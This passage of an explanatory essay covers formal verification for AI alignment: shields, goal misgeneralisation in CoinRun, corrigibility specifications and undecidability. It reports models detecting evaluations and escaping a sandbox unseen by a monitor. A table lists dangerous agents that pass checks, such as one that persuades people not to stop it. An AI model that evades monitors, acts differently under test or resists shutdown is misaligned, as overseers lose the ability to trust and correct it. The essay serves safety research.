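Shielding, a method from reinforcement learning, provides a guarantee without any proof about the agent's network. A verified component called a shield sits between the agent and the environment. Engineers compute a set of safe states, each of which has at least one action that keeps the system in the set. Whenever the agent proposes an action that could lead out of the set, the shield replaces it with a safe one. In another version, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from.

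The invariant for the cruise control can serve as the safe set. With gap p, closing speed v and strongest braking B, a state is safe if p is positive and 2Bp ≥ v². Let B be 5 metres per second squared, and suppose that the agent chooses an acceleration a once a second while the lead car keeps a constant speed. One second later:

p′ = p − v − a/2

v′ = v + a

Suppose the gap is 22 metres and the closing speed is 10 metres per second. The state is safe because 2 × 5 × 22 = 220 is more than 10² = 100. These are the results of three possible actions:

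| Proposed acceleration | Next gap | Next closing speed | 2Bp′ | v′² | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 11 m | 12 m/s | 110 | 144 | blocks |
| 0 | 12 m | 10 m/s | 120 | 100 | allows |
| −5 | 14.5 m | 5 m/s | 145 | 25 | allows |

If the agent proposes to accelerate at 2, the shield can brake instead. Full braking from a safe state always keeps the car safe, so the shield always has a safe action available. If the car starts in the safe set and the model is correct, it stays safe for a trip of any length. The proof doesn't refer to the agent's weights, so it holds whether the agent has 100 neurons or 70 billion parameters.

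*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a closely related design, in which a cautious backup controller stands by while a more capable one runs the system. The verifier only has to check that, over the next couple of steps, the backup could still bring the system back to safety, rather than prove that the capable controller is safe for the whole run. This partly answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods, since continuously repeating a short check can protect the system over a long period.

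Shields are limited by the same two inputs as any other proof. The one in the example wouldn't prevent a crash if the lead car braked suddenly, because the model assumes the lead car won't do that. A shield that checks only the gap and the speed also won't stop the agent from driving to the wrong city. Every state in the safe set must have a safe action available, and for some systems nobody knows of one. A car can brake, but an agent that has already sent a message to thousands of people may have no equivalent action.

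The guarantee covers which actions the agent may take, and it holds regardless of the agent's aims. A network that has learned to drive carefully and one that would crash the car if it could are equally safe behind the same working shield. If someone removes the shield, the proof no longer applies to either network.

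## Whether a proof can be about an agent's goals

A shield keeps a car safe whatever goal its network has learned. An alignment guarantee would also have to cover the goal itself, and an agent can behave well in training while having the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only thing that earns points. In every training level, it was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

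The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. The reward was already correct, so correcting it could not have fixed the problem.

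*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, while a program that only runs and jumps to the right got it in 55.5%. The agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

### A corridor with a coin

A corridor of eleven squares is enough to show what this means for a proof. Number the squares from 0 to 10 and put a pit to the left of square 0. Let x be the agent's position and c the coin's. At each step the agent moves one square or stays where it is, and it stops when it reaches the coin. The specification is

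G (x ≥ 0) and F (x = c)

In words, the agent never falls into the pit and eventually reaches the coin.

Suppose the coin is always on square 10 and the agent always moves right. It never moves left, so it can't fall into the pit. Its distance to the coin, 10 − x, shrinks by 1 at every step, so it reaches the coin within ten steps. This proves the whole specification for every starting square.

If the coin can be on any square, the agent sometimes fails to reach it. For example, if the agent starts on square 6 and the coin is on square 3, the agent walks to square 10 and stays there. It fails this way whenever the coin is behind it, which is the case in 55 of the 121 combinations of starting square and coin square. An agent that moves towards the coin succeeds in all 121.

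| Environment model | Agent that moves right | Agent that moves to the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Agent starts anywhere, coin on square 10 | proved | proved |
| Agent starts on square 0, coin anywhere | proved | proved |
| Agent and coin both start anywhere | fails in 55 of 121 cases | proved |

In the second model, varying the coin's position makes no difference. An agent that starts at the left end and moves right passes over every square, so it always finds the coin. The proof fails only when the model also allows the coin to be behind the agent.

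More generally, if two agents choose the same action in every state they can reach in the model, they produce the same runs, so any statement about those runs is true of both agents or of neither. Verification can therefore distinguish two goals only if they lead to different actions in some modelled situation and the specification is sensitive to that difference. Both agents avoid the pit in all three models, so the safety property alone never distinguishes them.

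Adding situations rules out some goals but leaves others. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it carried on through. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour rather than shape. A proof that it always reaches yellow lines would have been true but would not have revealed this.

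Once developers know which situation is missing from the training, they can often fix the agent by adding it. CoinRun agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues varied the position of cheese within a region in one corner of a maze, the agent kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large. It is hard to predict how much variety will be enough. For a system small enough to verify, a proof would settle whether the training had worked in every modelled situation.

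### Why suspicion of a test can't fool a proof

The best argument for proofs about alignment is that current models often detect when they are being tested. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

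A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently as a result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's own audits, which looked at the model's internal activity as well as its output. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the auditors' tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. According to cheema, Anthropic published little about how large these effects were or whether they made the model look better or worse.

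Monitoring deployed models is also becoming less reliable. In one AISI experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a weakly protected sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do. A monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. Of the attempts it made, 45% succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

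A network might behave differently when it detects a test. A proof avoids this problem because the detection is computed from the network's weights and input, and the proof can cover inputs that look like tests as well as inputs that look real.

Suppose the corridor has a sky that is blue in every test and grey in real use. An agent that goes to the coin under a blue sky and to the right under a grey one passes all 121 tests. A model with both colours has 242 starting states, and the verifier finds the 55 from which the agent fails. But if the people who wrote the model included only blue skies, the verifier will certify this agent.

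The proof therefore covers only modelled inputs, and a language model could react to far more cues than a sky, such as a date, a news story or the way a company formats its files. An environment model that allows any text would include every such cue, but the property may then be false or impossible to prove, as explained in the section on transformers.

### Working out a goal from behaviour

Researchers could try to state the goal itself mathematically instead of adding more situations. One candidate is a reward function, which gives every outcome a score. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make an agent's behaviour the best choice.

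More than one reward can explain the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues give two reasons, which they take from earlier work by Amin and Singh. The first is that behaviour can't reveal the scale of the reward, which is harmless because the best behaviour is the same whether reaching the coin earns 1 point or 10. The second is that observed behaviour may be best under two rewards that would lead to different behaviour somewhere else. In the corridor with the coin on square 10, moving right is best whether the agent earns points for the coin, for the last square or for touching the wall. It is also best if every outcome earns zero, because then no action is better than another.

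Letting the coin lie anywhere in the corridor rules out a reward given only for reaching the last square. It doesn't rule out a reward of 1 for the coin and 1,000 for pressing a red button, because the corridor has no button. A proof that an agent's behaviour in the corridor is optimal when only the coin is rewarded would also prove that it is optimal when the button is rewarded too.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing the probabilities that two explanations give to an agent's run. One explanation is that the agent is pursuing some reward, and the other is that it is following a fixed rule without a goal. The run counts as goal misgeneralisation if the reward explanation gives it the higher probability but the agent earns little of the intended reward. They tested the definition in a small grid where each possible goal was to reach one particular square. When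 an agent kept returning to the place where the goal had been in training, the reward explanation gave its run a probability about 8 million times as high as the fixed-rule explanation did. The fixed-rule explanation was better for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck.

The definition separates a wrong goal from a lack of skill, but it needs a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors are generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

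### Measuring whether there is a goal at all

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score for how strongly a system's behaviour suggests that it pursues a given goal. The score measures how much better someone could predict the system's choices by assuming it pursues the goal, more or less competently, than by assuming it chooses at random.

Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the cheese gives that move a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is

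0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess averages ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because its choices are just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative for running away would distinguish the two.

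The score has the same problem as the corridor proof. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 both for pursuing the cheese and for pursuing the right-hand side. If the cheese is on each side half the time, the mouse's score for the cheese drops to 0, while its score for the right-hand side stays at 0.69.

For a small system in a known environment, the score is a number that a theorem could put a bound on. But the score depends on which variables someone chooses to measure, so a system that pursues something nobody thought to measure can score misleadingly low. Any system that always gives the same response to the same input gets the maximum score for "pursuing" its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model against the text it writes would not be very insightful.

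The algorithm for unknown goals searches through many possible goals, using a neural network to represent them, and reports the highest score it finds. Because the search may miss a goal with a higher score, the result is only a lower bound on the true maximum. A verifier would need an upper bound to certify that a system isn't pursuing any goal of a certain kind.

### Corrigibility as a specification

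A less ambitious aim is corrigibility, meaning that an agent accepts correction and shutdown by people. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) defines it formally. In the simplest version, the agent can either act immediately and disable its off switch, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow or reject it.

Nayebi gives the agent five separate scores instead of one reward. In order of priority, they are for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for acting without approval.

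Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Waiting earns +1 on the first score and acting earns −1, so waiting gains 20 points after weighting. Waiting also leaves the off switch alone, so it loses nothing on the second score. It loses at most 12 points on truthfulness, 5 on irreversible effects and 2 on the task, a total of 19. An agent that maximises the weighted total will therefore always wait.

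The conclusion depends on the premise that the agent maximises this total, or comes close to it. The CoinRun agents also had a correct reward, but they learned something else. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as "the ordinary ML task of data coverage and generalization", which is the task on which the CoinRun agents failed. The theorem shows that these goals would make an agent corrigible, but someone would still have to show that a particular network has them.

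A further problem with the version for longer tasks, as published, is that it requires a very low discount factor γ, which sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. The theorem assumes that each safety margin is larger than 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where W is the combined weight of the five scores. But the margin against irreversible actions is smaller than the fourth weight, and the theorem's other conditions make W more than 4.5 times that weight. All these conditions can hold together only if γ is below 0.1, whereas reinforcement learning typically uses values above 0.9. A γ that low also puts a factor of more than a billion into the limit on the probability of failure after only ten steps, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about an agent that plans ahead.

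The definition is still useful without the theorem. "The agent never disables the switch" and "the agent stops when someone tells it to" are statements about behaviour, and a verifier could check them on a trained network without assuming anything about the agent's goals.

### Reading goals from hidden states

Two agents that behave identically may still work differently inside, so a specification could refer to the network's hidden states. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply their measure to these states for this reason. They also expect that understanding a network's learned algorithm could reveal its goals in a way that holds up in new situations, although in 2024 they considered this research to be at a very early stage.

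Such a specification is easy to write, as Hosseini and colleagues pointed out for recurrent agents, but harder to interpret. Suppose the seventh hidden number in the corridor agent is always 10 during training, and a verifier proves that the agent always moves towards the square with that number. The number could represent the coin's position or the end of the corridor, and the proof is equally valid either way. To find out which it represents, someone would have to move the coin and see whether the number changes.

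An agent's internal quantities can be misleading about its goal, as one was in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest when the character stood next to the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. But when the wall was passable, the actor moved the character straight through it and kept going right. A specification based on the critic would therefore have described a goal that the agent did not pursue.

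The compact proofs in the section on transformers also relied on an interpretation of the network's inner workings, but they proved statements about its answers. If the interpretation had been wrong, the proofs would have guaranteed a lower accuracy, but the guarantee would still have held. When a specification is about hidden states, a proof based on a wrong interpretation is still valid, but it is about something other than what researchers intended. Researchers therefore need independent evidence of what a hidden number represents, such as experiments that change one thing at a time.

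### What Rice's theorem rules out

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. The argument is based on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that for any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

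The reason is the same as for the undecidability of unbounded reachability. For any program P, we can build an agent that runs P and then jumps into the pit if P finishes. The agent is safe exactly if P runs forever. A verifier that gave the right answer for every such agent would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

As with unbounded reachability, this still allows proofs about particular programs, such as the agent that moves right, and sound verifiers that sometimes return "unknown". Developers can also design an agent so that a proof is possible, instead of accepting arbitrary programs. Melo and colleagues similarly want alignment to be built into the architecture, together with a guarantee that the system always halts, instead of trying to establish alignment afterwards for an arbitrary model.

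For a fixed network, a finite set of inputs and a limited number of steps, the question is decidable, because a computer could in principle try every case. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) accepts this, though it argues that alignment can't be verified in general. But trying every case may take too long. Chess, one of the paper's examples, has about 10⁴⁴ positions, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 3 × 10²⁷ years.

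Nayebi is more optimistic and states that, for a limited number of steps, a randomised algorithm can quickly decide whether any agent has zero probability of misbehaving. This can't be right in general unless the NP-complete problems in earlier sections can also be solved quickly. Suppose the environment produces 100 random bits and the agent misbehaves for only one pattern. The probability of failure is about 10⁻³⁰, so a billion trial runs would almost certainly find no failures. Deciding whether such a pattern exists is as hard as those NP-complete problems. Sampling can show that failures are probably rare, but it would miss a model that misbehaves only after one specific trigger.

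Gumbau Mezquita's second argument concerns systems that modify themselves. Even if one version is safe, no algorithm can determine for every system whether the next version will be. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose the corridor agent proposes a new version of itself every week, and a checker installs it only after checking that it meets the specification for all 121 combinations of agent and coin. The agent can keep changing, and every installed version meets the specification. The checker may reject some safe proposals if it can't verify them in time. Gumbau Mezquita counts such methods as giving up some of the system's generality, which is fair, but a restricted system may still do a great deal. The practical difficulty is building such a checker for large networks.

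### Properties that need no theory of goals

"The agent never does X" and "the agent is trying to do Y" are different kinds of claim. In the first corridor, the agent that moves right always reaches the coin, though it isn't trying to. Another agent might try to reach the coin and fail because it can't see well. Knowing an agent's goal is useful mainly because it helps predict what the agent will do in situations nobody has examined. A proof covers only the situations in its model, so it can't supply that prediction.

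Several properties of the first kind would still matter for alignment. Each needs precise definitions and an environment model, but not a theory of goals. For each property, the last column describes an agent that would satisfy it and still be dangerous.

| Property | What a verifier would have to prove | A dangerous agent that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on request | after every stop command, the agent halts within k steps | one that persuades people not to give the command |
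| Leaves oversight alone | no action disables the off switch or changes the logs | one that does its damage before anyone reads the logs |
| Stays in its sandbox | every file it changes and every connection it makes is on an approved list | one that writes harmful code in an approved folder |
| Passes on its limits | every program it starts satisfies the same properties | one that does the harm itself |
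| Ignores whether it is a test | inputs that differ only in signs of a test lead to the same action | one that behaves equally badly in both cases |

For the first three, a shield that blocks forbidden connections or cuts the power may be easier to verify than the agent, provided the agent can't get around the shield.

The last property is what cheema calls evaluation invariance. It compares two runs, so a verifier would join two copies of the network and give them inputs that differ only in the signs of a test. In the corridor, it would check that the agent chooses the same action under a blue sky as under a grey one, for each position of agent and coin. For a language model, someone would have to list the signs to vary and exclude cases where the right answer depends on whether it is a test, such as when a user asks, "Is this a test?"

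Evaluation invariance would make ordinary tests more informative, although it doesn't show that the agent's behaviour is good. An agent that moves to the right under both blue and grey skies is invariant, but the 121 tests under a blue sky would expose that behaviour. If an agent passed all of those tests, a proof of invariance would extend the result to grey skies.
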